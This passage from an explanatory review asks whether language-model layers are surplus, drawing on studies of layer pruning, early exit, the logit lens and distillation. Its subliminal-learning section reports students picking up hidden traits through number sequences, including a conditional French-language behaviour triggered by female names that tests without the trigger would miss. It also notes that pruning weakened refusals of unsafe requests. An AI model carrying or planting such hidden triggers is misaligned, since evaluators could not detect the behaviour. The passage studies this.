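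The models answered 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6" without having to write any working. Only the first token of each answer counted, and it was correct if the right digit scored highest among the ten digits. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy, in roughly the same places as on GSM8K. With 25% of the layers removed, average accuracy across the models fell to 29%. Healing recovered only part of the loss, bringing Llama to about 50%, compared with 60% originally.

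This is good evidence that pruning damages arithmetic itself and not just long answers. But it doesn't show that the model does arithmetic in the deleted layers. Deleting a layer gives every later layer an unfamiliar input, so the calculation might happen in a later layer and fail for that reason.

When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 of Qwen, the number of generated programs with unmatched parentheses also rose sharply. In one example, a pruned model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one, which stops the program from running. Healing did not fully fix this. Errors were more common on MBPP+, where the model writes a program from a description, than on HumanEval+, where it continues a function from its first line. Many of the healed Qwen model's HumanEval+ programs were valid code that gave wrong results, so fixing the syntax would not have been enough.

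Pruned models also tend to repeat themselves, but the single-layer results don't support repetition as a full explanation for their failures. Some researchers had considered it the main cause. Removing a single layer could sharply reduce Qwen's and Llama's performance in maths and code while their text remained largely fluent. Removing layer 24 of Mistral made it produce rambling text after valid answers but did not lower its task scores.

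### Correcting for lucky guesses

Removing layers harms small models even more, partly because they have fewer to lose. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four instruction-tuned models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and measured six capabilities: calling software functions with the right arguments, maths, writing valid structured data (JSON), following instructions, knowledge (measured with MMLU), and refusing unsafe requests. All four models refused unsafe requests less often after pruning.

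This table shows retention before any healing, as a fraction of the original score.

| Model | Layers removed | Function calling | Maths | Structured data | Instructions | Knowledge | Knowledge, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
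| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Scores for function calling and maths fell almost to zero in all four models. The zeros for function calling may overstate the lost ability, because a call that a computer can't read gets no credit. After pruning, only 6% of Llama's calls and none of Qwen's were readable. Some of these models might still have been able to choose the right function.

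Knowledge seems to have survived much better, but a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of MMLU's four-option questions right. Dhoka and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much of the model's advantage over guessing remains:

corrected retention = (pruned score − chance) / (original score − chance)

Dhoka and colleagues used a sample of 300 MMLU questions, on which guessing earns about 75 correct answers. Their published figures imply that Llama-3.2-1B got 97 right before pruning and 74 after losing two layers, so the pruned model did no better than chance. Retention corrected for guessing is (74 − 75)/(97 − 75), or −0.05. Raw retention is 74/97, or 0.76, which would suggest that the deleted layers contributed little, even though the pruned model had lost all the knowledge the test could detect. The original model beat guessing by only 22 answers, and for that reason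 they describe the knowledge results for Llama and OLMo as fragile.

After the correction, the order in which capabilities broke was also less similar across the four models. Their agreement score, where 1 means identical rankings, fell from 0.92 to 0.62. Function calling and maths were still among the worst-hit capabilities in every model, but the order of the rest varied.

Guessing doesn't explain all the 2024 results. The same formula lowers the MMLU retention of Men and colleagues' pruned Llama-2-7B only from 0.97 to 0.93, so that model kept most of the knowledge that MMLU tests. Its retention on HellaSwag falls further, from 0.74 to 0.61. For the healed Llama of Shrestha and colleagues, correcting each of the seven multiple-choice tests lowers average retention from 90% to about 76%. Much of that drop comes from OpenBookQA, a four-option test on which the healed model got 26% right,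 about what guessing would give. The correction shrinks the gap between choosing answers and writing them by more than half, but doesn't eliminate it.

### Layers a model can spare

A defender of pruning can reply that 25% is a lot to remove at once, and that some layers are dispensable for some purposes. Shrestha and colleagues' single-layer tests support this. Removing any one of several early layers in Qwen, or of some deeper layers in Llama, had minimal effect on the writing tasks. With two layers removed, and after healing, the best versions of Llama and Qwen kept 86% and 90%, respectively, of their average performance on the four writing tests.

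Choosing the layers more carefully also helps. *SimDiff* (2026) reports that selecting layers by cosine distance alone can cause a catastrophic collapse in some models. Its method, which also measures how much each layer changes the stream, retains over 91% of Llama-2-7B's performance after a quarter of the model is pruned. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared a standard similarity measure with a direct test of whether two layers could trade places without changing the model's predictions. On Qwen3-8B, removing the layer picked by similarity raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer picked by the swap test.

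Garcia also copied one layer's weights over another's in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model. This changed the model's predictions only slightly on average for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers. The result doesn't establish that neighbouring layers duplicate each other, because copying would also have little effect if both layers did very little.

A layer that seems safe to remove when tested on one task may matter for another. When Shrestha and colleagues removed two layers from the end of Llama and healed it, the model kept 87% of its score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, but under 4% of its score on XSum, a summarisation benchmark. Removing two layers chosen by Block Influence instead preserved 98% of the XSum score, so the damage to summarisation depends heavily on which layers are removed.

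A layer may also be safe to remove only while others remain. When Dhoka and colleagues removed one layer from Llama-3.2-1B, the model kept at least 75% of every capability except maths, but when they removed two, function calling fell to zero. This could happen if each layer can compensate for the loss of the other, or if two separate, moderate losses are enough to make every call unreadable.

Interactions between layers are not always this large. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two layers that do the least damage when removed separately are not necessarily the best pair to remove together. But in its example, removing those two layers gave a perplexity of 15.45, and removing the best pair gave 15.43, a difference too small to matter in practice.

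### Recovery after healing

When Dhoka and colleagues increased the healing data from 1 million to 4.48 million tokens, maths retention rose from 0.38 to 0.58 in Llama, from 0.21 to 0.29 in Qwen, from 0.15 to 0.34 in SmolLM2 and from 0.21 to 0.37 in OLMo. Longer runs might well recover even more. But the gains may not carry over to other maths problems, because the maths part of the healing data came from GSM8K's own training problems. With the extra data, SmolLM2's function calling fell from 0.93 to 0.77.

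A successful recovery doesn't show that the removed layers were idle. Healing changes the remaining layers, which can learn to do what the missing ones did, as the surviving heads did in Voita and colleagues' translation model. When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from the end of Llama-2-70B, its question-answering scores fell rapidly towards chance as they cut deeper, which indicates that the removed layers had been contributing. After healing, the model performed about as well as one from which they had removed layers chosen by angular distance.

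Gromov and colleagues interpret healing as repairing the mismatch at the cut rather than teaching the model new knowledge. This is plausible because the 328 million tokens used for healing are less than 0.02% of the more than 2 trillion that Llama 2 trained on, probably far too few to relearn a broad range of facts. The facts that MMLU tests may therefore have already been available in the earlier layers. But the later layers could still have been doing something necessary with them, such as putting them into a form that the final layer can use. An explanation of how the original model answers a question would have to include that step, even if a short training run can teach the remaining layers to work without it.

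How much a pruned model recovers also depends on what it is then trained on. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers by Block Influence. The model reached 6.8% of its original XSum score after healing on the answers supplied with Dolci, but 75.4% after healing on its own answers to the same prompts. The same layers can therefore look essential for summarisation or mostly dispensable, depending on the healing data.

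Healing can make a model better at a task than it was before pruning. Dhoka and colleagues' pruned Llama-3.2-1B wrote valid structured data 6% as often as the original model, but after 1 million tokens of healing, it did so 1.49 times as often as the original. A healed model's score therefore isn't a clean measure of what the remaining layers contributed before pruning.

The score before healing has the opposite flaw, because it reflects both the loss of what the missing layers contributed and the harm that unfamiliar input does to later layers (spoofing). After losing eight layers, Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 0.9%, then rose to 60.1% after its best healing run. The drop to 0.9% probably overstates how much of the model's mathematical ability depended on those layers, and the smaller drop that remained after healing probably understates it.

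## Reading the answer before the last layer

Pruning removes a layer for every token, whereas early exit lets a model stop at a different depth for each token. The model runs its layers in order until it meets a stopping criterion, then predicts the next token from the residual stream at that point and skips the remaining layers. If most tokens can exit halfway, the second half of the network might seem to add little.

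To read a token early, one takes the model's output head, which normally follows the last layer, and applies it to the stream after an earlier layer ℓ:

logits_ℓ = W · Norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream at the last position, Norm is the model's final normalisation, and W is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary. Interpretability researchers call this readout the logit lens.

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) have the model exit at the first layer where a confidence score reaches a threshold. They tried three scores: the gap between the two highest token probabilities, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after a layer, and the output of a small classifier that predicts whether the early token will match the final one. They also tested an oracle, which is given the full model's choice in advance and exits as soon as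 the top token matches it. In a summarisation model with eight decoder layers, the oracle needed only 1.53 layers per token on average, with almost no loss in quality. But they had trained this model to predict well from every layer, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models.

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) identify two assumptions behind early exit. The first is that many tokens are easy to predict, so the prediction settles well before the last layer. The second is that many layers are redundant for any single token, so the output head can turn a middle layer's stream directly into a sensible prediction.

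### How much recent models can skip

Wei and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of four datasets: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and HumanEval (coding problems). They measured savings by the skip ratio, which is (L − ℓ)/L for a token that exits after layer ℓ of L.

To estimate the best achievable savings, they ran an oracle on MMLU and GSM8K. It computed all the layers, then took the token from the first layer whose logits reached a threshold cosine similarity with the final logits. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping accuracy loss within about five percentage points.

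| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early | MMLU layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full → early | GSM8K layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 21% → 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 37% → 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 85% → 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% → 24% | 0.00% | 53% → 53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 54% → 51% | 0.62% |
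| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 61% → 57% | 4.48% |

On MMLU, Llama2-7B could skip about one and a half of its 32 layers per token. Llama3-8B could skip about one layer for every 17 tokens.

Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit is becoming less effective as newer training methods leave less redundancy, but this trend is clearer within the Llama family than across all the models in their table. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, skips more than any other model. Qwen3-8B scores 0.51 on their overall measure, which combines skip ratio with similarity to the final layer, compared with 0.36 for the older Qwen2-7B and 0.52 for Llama2-7B.

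Larger models generally scored higher. Dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token, also generally scored higher than mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks. But the architecture comparison used only one model of each kind, and GPT-OSS-20B is itself a mixture of experts.

The oracle's savings are also not an upper limit. The oracle requires all the logits to resemble the final ones, although generating the same text only requires the same top token, and it reads middle layers through a head trained to read the last layer's output.

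Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, measured how much this second problem matters. Halfway through the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, the unmodified output head produced an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time. Kaplan counted a token as acceptable if it was among the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the full model's probability. After Kaplan fitted a single matrix to translate the stream into the format the head uses, the rate rose to between 61% and 78%, depending on the kind of text. So the tiny skip ratios in the table may partly reflect a format mismatch, and much of the information could already be in the stream.

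### What the later layers add

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether later layers build on earlier ones. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, then ran it again with one layer s skipped. For every later layer l, they measured the relative change in its contribution:

‖Δ_l − Δ̄_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖

Here Δ_l is what layer l adds to the stream in the normal run, and Δ̄_l is what it adds when s is missing. They recorded the largest change across tokens and prompts so that even a rarely used dependence would show up.

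Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Yet the layers in the second half were about as important as the others for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers adjust the prediction largely independently and don't build on one another's intermediate results.

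In a second experiment, they skipped one layer for all tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after that position. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. This matters for early exit because a token that stops halfway leaves no keys and values in the upper layers for later tokens to use. The experiment suggests that these gaps should do little harm, but it skipped only one layer at a time, whereas early exit skips all the remaining layers together. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) reports that leaving the gaps unfilled severely degrades performance.

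Not every result fits a simple division into two halves. Csordás and colleagues found an exception in Qwen 3 32B. Its early layers barely build on one another, and it starts combining information across tokens only around layer 40. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for the point where a model shifts from building features to refining predictions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, this point was 43% of the way through the network by one measure and 89% by another.

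Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more layers on harder problems. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They tested models on short family stories. To work out how two people in a story are related, the model has to combine between two and ten relationships, such as "son" and "sister". In several of the larger models, the right answer started to emerge a few layers earlier when there were fewer relationships to combine. Their test isolates one answer token. Averaging over all the tokens of an answer could hide such a difference.

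### Early guesses and difficult tokens

How many layers a prediction needs also depends on the kind of token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) followed predictions through four models using the tuned lens, which uses a fitted translation for each layer, much like Kaplan's matrix. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia. By the last layer, about 80% of these guesses had changed.

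In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Facts generally took more layers than determiners, especially at the start of a long answer. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token fact, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. For example, "City" is much easier to predict once the model has written "New York".

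Some of the correct early predictions may be coincidences. A model that predicts "the" by default will be right whenever the next word is "the", even if it has used little of the context. The later layers then appear unnecessary for that token, although in another sentence they would have changed the prediction.

On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the choice between them came later. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this without the lens by copying the stream from a sentiment question into a run on an MMLU question. Pythia still answered with A, B, C or D when they copied it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late one. On the sentiment task, Pythia on average favoured "positive" until the last layer, so exiting early could give the wrong label for a negative review.

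### How small disagreements add up

A layer can leave the top token unchanged almost every time and still be important for a long answer. Suppose that leaving out some late layers changes 1% of tokens. If the changes are independent, the chance that a 200-token answer contains none is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

About 87% of the long answers would differ in at least one token, compared with 1% of one-token answers. The tokens would have to agree about 99.95% of the time for 90% of the long answers to stay identical.

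This helps explain why deleting layers often damages written answers more than multiple-choice scores, including when Song and colleagues scored the same questions both ways. It can't be the whole explanation, because pruned models also failed at arithmetic that required only a single digit. Deleting a layer also disrupts the layers after it, which early exit skips, and experiments by Csordás and colleagues suggest that this disruption is greatest when the deleted layer is in the first half of the network.

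A changed answer isn't necessarily wrong. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a model writing "long and wonderful" instead of "wonderful and long". In Shen and Zou's system, Llama 3.2 1B with early exits chose the same next token as the full model 98.03% of the time on GSM8K, where answers averaged about 100 tokens. If tokens changed independently, only about 14% of answers would stay identical, yet accuracy fell only from 33.5% to 29.3%. Many of the changes must have been harmless or concentrated in the same answers. But this is weak evidence that the later layers are dispensable, because tokens that "exit" still pass through compressed copies of them.

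Kaplan's system actually skipped layers, and the damage was much greater. Three models each solved all 60 simple arithmetic word problems when run in full. Kaplan then let them exit halfway through their layers whenever the fitted readout gave its top token a probability above 0.7, or above 0.85 in a stricter version.

| Model | Full model | Exit above 0.7 | Exit above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
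| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

With the looser threshold, 87.4% of the 7B model's early tokens on arithmetic were acceptable, the highest rate among the seven kinds of text Kaplan tested. The wording around a calculation is predictable, and only about five of an answer's roughly 200 tokens state the result, so errors in them barely affect the average. When a question asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the model with early exits wrote a plausible introduction and then "Miles: 1000".

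Some of this loss comes indirectly from the missing computation in the upper layers, because later tokens relied on approximate keys and values, and every wrong token became part of the text that the model continued from. When Kaplan read every token from the middle layer of a smaller model, the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens.

### Where an answer becomes readable

When an early readout agrees with the final output, the stream at that layer contains enough information for that readout to produce the token. The layer where this first happens depends on both the model and the readout. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), switching from the logit lens to a tuned lens made one circuit visible six layers earlier, although the model's computation was the same.

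Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way, because an answer that becomes readable later in one model isn't necessarily computed later. Curth and colleagues could read family relationships with the logit lens from about two-thirds of the way through the network, earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. They suggest that training leaves some models' middle layers closer to the output format than others'.

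A fitted readout has the opposite risk, because it may perform some of the computation that later layers normally do. To check whether their lens was simply biased towards common words, Gupta and colleagues cut the influence of "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained one of the most frequent early guesses. Kaplan found that adding a small neural network to the fitted matrix raised the share of acceptable tokens only from 63.8% to 64.5%. The small gain suggests that the main limit was the information available at that depth, though it doesn't show how the full model uses that information.

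An answer can also be readable even if the later layers don't use it. For this reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) pairs logit-lens readings with interventions on the stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the lens as correlational. To establish where the model computes an answer, researchers have to change the stream or the layers and see whether the output changes.

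The final layers may even replace a correct answer. On the ten-step family stories, Curth and colleagues could read the right relationship from the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50% of the time, but the model's final output was right only 10% of the time. Its top prediction was often a blank line to fill in, perhaps partly because the prompts lacked the chat format the model was trained on. An explanation that stopped at the middle layers would account for the correct relationship but not for the blank the model produced.

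## Distilling a model into a smaller one

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. DistilGPT-2, for example, has 6 layers and 82 million parameters, while its teacher, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and 124 million. If a student like this could do everything its teacher does, that might suggest that most of the teacher was unnecessary and that explaining the student would also explain the teacher.

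### The training target

In the standard method, which *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) introduced, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token, not just its top choice. One first divides each model's logits by a temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. A higher temperature therefore gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks the less likely tokens. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, averaged over the training text:

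loss = E[Σᵢ pᵢ(teacher) · log(pᵢ(teacher) / pᵢ(student))]

This is zero only if the distributions are identical, which a small student typically can't achieve.

The distillation loss has no term for the teacher's components. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that matching only the final outputs ignores much of the information in the teacher's internal computations. Even a student that matched the teacher's outputs perfectly would therefore prove only that a smaller mechanism can produce them, not that the teacher uses that mechanism.

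If the teacher in the two-path toy model combines its paths by AND, it fails when either is missing. A student with a single path still gives the same output as the intact teacher, so its loss is zero even though the teacher needs both paths.

### GPT-2 and its student

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared how GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 continue a number sequence embedded in text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They scored each model by the logit difference between the correct next number and the last number given. To find the circuits, they ablated components in turn and kept those whose removal cut the score by at least 20%. Each circuit kept about 80% of its model's score when run alone, and ablating the circuit pushed the score below zero. (Haskins and Adams call the first result completeness and the second faithfulness, the reverse of the usage here.)

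The table shows how much of its score each model lost when they ablated the main head for each function.

| Function of the head | Loss in GPT-2 | Loss in DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relating items to earlier ones | 27.8% | no such head found |
| Detecting the numbers | 33.2% | 87.7% |
| Moving them to the last position | 41.6% | 72.8% |
| Finding the next number | 34.9% | 77.6% |

The first row is direct evidence against the surplus argument. GPT-2 loses more than a quarter of its score without this head, even though DistilGPT-2 can do the task with no counterpart to it. Haskins and Adams found that the head mainly encodes the previous number, whereas earlier researchers thought it detected repeated items. The head's absence may lower DistilGPT-2's score, which is only 3.75 compared with 6.12 for GPT-2, but they didn't test whether the missing head is the reason.

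The student also seems to have merged some functions. One of its MLP blocks resembles two of the teacher's, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, and all three seem to help produce the next number. Another of the teacher's MLP blocks pushes it towards repeating the last number, and ablating that block raised the teacher's score by 0.146. The student has no close match for that block, so in this case it seems to have lost something the task didn't need.

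The student relies more than the teacher on all three heads, but the percentages in the table exaggerate the difference because the student's score was lower before ablation. Ablating the number-detecting head lowers the teacher's score by about 2.0 logits and the student's by 3.3. The drops are 2.5 and 2.7 for the head that moves the numbers, and 2.1 and 2.9 for the head that finds the next number.

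The student probably inherited these three heads from the teacher. DistilGPT-2 started with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, and each of the three has the same head number as the teacher head it resembles. For example, head 1 in layer 4 of the student resembles head 1 in layer 9 of the teacher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, found the same pair of heads at work in another task, completing sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Copying seems a simpler explanation than their account, in which the student actively moved the mechanism to a shallower layer.

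DistilGPT-2 did well on that task, with 87.3% accuracy compared with GPT-2's 94.0%. But on indirect object identification, its accuracy was 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names, while GPT-2's was 94.8%. One possible explanation, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test, is that DistilGPT-2 tends to predict whichever name appears more often. They found no head in DistilGPT-2 that does what GPT-2's name-copying heads do.

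The paper suggests that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit within the student's depth. This is plausible, but the teacher's circuits for both tasks depend on attention heads in its last few layers, so dependence on late layers can't by itself explain why only one circuit survived. The paper covers only two circuits in one pair of models, and it acknowledges that the student may have some other mechanism for choosing names.

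DistilGPT-2 therefore does not match its teacher. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text is also worse, 49.3 compared with the teacher's 33.0, but that average doesn't show which abilities it lost. Distillation can also remove memorised text. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) identified 696 examples that a 12-billion-parameter teacher and an ordinarily trained 1.4-billion-parameter model had both memorised, but a distilled 1.4-billion-parameter student had not.

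### Robustness in other pairs

Haskins and Adams also ablated every head and MLP block, one at a time, in three pairs of models and averaged the losses on the number-sequence task. BERT and its student DistilBERT read text in both directions, unlike the other models. Minitron is a 4-billion-parameter student of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Teacher and student | Mean loss, teacher | Mean loss, student | Ratio |
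|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 12.2% | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron | 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.6 |

Each student has half as many layers as its teacher. If the losses added up to the same total in both models, the student's average loss would be twice as high because it has half as many components. Only the part of the ratio above 2 is evidence that the student relies more heavily on its components overall.

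One pair of MLP blocks in the BERT models is an exception. Their activations had a cosine similarity of 0.93, but ablating the teacher's block lowered the teacher's score by 76.7%, while ablating the student's block lowered the student's score by only 5.0%. Components with similar activations therefore don't always matter equally. Both BERT models also did poorly on the task, which makes their results noisier.

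The Llama pair provides better evidence of heavier reliance because the student scored slightly higher than its teacher on the task, so a low starting score can't explain its larger losses. Eight of Minitron's components each lowered its score by at least 20% when ablated, compared with two of the teacher's. The contrast was weaker on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where about ten of Minitron's 528 components (1.89%) and about seven of Llama's 1,056 (0.66%) each lowered the score by more than 10%.

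*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar concentration using a different method. Distilled students relied on fewer interactions than students trained without distillation, and their strongest interactions overlapped more with the teacher's. So studying a student may help identify its teacher's most prominent mechanisms but miss many of the others.

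### What Minitron lost

Minitron is a stronger test of what distillation can recover. According to *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), its developers removed 16 consecutive layers from a 32-layer model, choosing the block whose removal least reduced accuracy on Winogrande, a commonsense multiple-choice test. They then trained the pruned model to match the original's output probabilities on 94 billion tokens, almost 300 times as many as Gromov and colleagues used to heal their pruned models.

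Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the released model with the same method they had used to heal their own pruned models. It then solved 23.9% of GSM8K's maths problems and 15.34% of MBPP+'s coding problems, retaining 49.2% and 34.3% of the original scores. Its score also failed to recover on the simple arithmetic test that required only one correct digit, where pruning had reduced the original Llama's 58% to 13%.

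The student did slightly better than its teacher at continuing number sequences but much worse at adding and subtracting. Anyone who tested only the sequences might have concluded that half of Llama's layers were unnecessary for working with numbers.

Shrestha and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, because Minitron differs from their pruned models in how many layers its developers removed, how they chose those layers, and how they trained the model afterwards. The released model also lacked the later training on maths, code and instructions that its developers used to get stronger results. Shrestha and colleagues don't argue that recovery is impossible.

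A different kind of distillation might also have preserved more. The earlier Minitron paper, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommends matching the teacher's intermediate states as well as its outputs when removing many layers. Haskins and Adams say this Minitron model was distilled by standard output matching.

### Matching the teacher's circuits

If matching outputs already gave the student the teacher's mechanism, training the student to match that mechanism directly should add little. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They used two tasks for which they could identify circuits. In entity tracking, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the contents of one. In the theory-of-mind task, the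 model must infer where a character believes an object is after someone else secretly moved it.

Wadhwa and colleagues paired student and teacher heads that affected performance similarly when ablated. They trained the student on the teacher's answers, adding a penalty of 1 − CKA for each pair. CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how closely two heads match in which inputs they represent as similar, on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they paired heads at random.

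| Student accuracy | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 68% | 72% | 55% | 58% |
| Matching output probabilities | 76% | 78% | 61% | 63% |
| Matching answers and paired heads | 77% | 82% | 64% | 65% |
| Matching answers and random heads | 58% | 63% | 49% | 49% |

The teacher scored 85% on entity tracking and 76% on theory of mind. Matching the paired heads raised the students' scores by 1 to 4 percentage points more than matching output probabilities did, while updating only 11–15% of their heads. Matching whole layers helped less, and matching random heads made the students worse than before training.

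In the 1B student on entity tracking, ordinary distillation, which trains on the teacher's answers alone, raised the average CKA between paired heads only from 0.37 to 0.41. Adding the penalty raised it to 0.71. Training with the penalty directly rewards higher CKA, so Wadhwa and colleagues also measured how much attention three of the student's heads gave to the correct object. This was 37% before training, 44% after training on answers alone, and 56% with the penalty.

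Training on answers therefore made the student more accurate without making these heads work much more like the teacher's. This supports the view that a student can match its teacher's behaviour without matching its mechanism. But pairing heads by ablation loss is a rough method, since two heads can be equally important for different reasons. Other student heads may also have moved closer to the teacher's mechanism. And the internal measurements don't cover the student trained on full output probabilities, which give it more information than answers alone.

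### Traits that the training data don't show

Distillation can also transfer more than the training data seem to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher prompted to love owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the sequences, and the student developed a preference for owls too. This worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for instance, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

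Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the network had ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that played no part in the teacher's training. The student learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. It acquired some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits without training on digit images, labels or the teacher's digit outputs.

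A simplified calculation shows why starting from the same weights matters. Suppose both networks start with weights θ₀ and training moves the teacher's weights to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. If the student takes one small step δ to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, then

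δ = ηJᵀJΔ, so δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the learning rate. Since the dot product can't be negative, imitating the teacher on any input never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's training. This is guaranteed only for a single step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) found in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that, in the digit experiment, the alignment remained weakly positive throughout training and contributed to the transfer.

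Later experiments show that identical starting weights help but aren't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used number sequences to pass animal preferences between small Pythia models. When the student and teacher came from the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and a different training data order, only 19% did, and their median gain was 0.8 points.

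The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. They found no effect when they updated all of a model's weights, although Tang and colleagues did find one in that setting.

A student can learn a conditional behaviour from its teacher through training data that never shows it, which matters to anyone judging the student by its test scores. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student from the same base model to match the teacher's probabilities on number sequences that contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training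 set, and on none of those with male names or no name.

This student was as large as its teacher, so the experiment doesn't address how much of a model is surplus. It does show the limits of matching a student to its teacher on one kind of input. The student learned to give French answers even though it was trained only on numbers, and a test without female names would not have revealed them.

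## Running a small circuit on its own

Running a circuit on its own keeps the model's original weights, unlike distillation, which produces a new network with new weights. This is the most direct test of whether a few components are sufficient for a behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the full model produces the behaviour in the same way.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known case is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. Their prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", fill 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name ("Mary" in this example) above the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

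A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that together carry out something like this rule.

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
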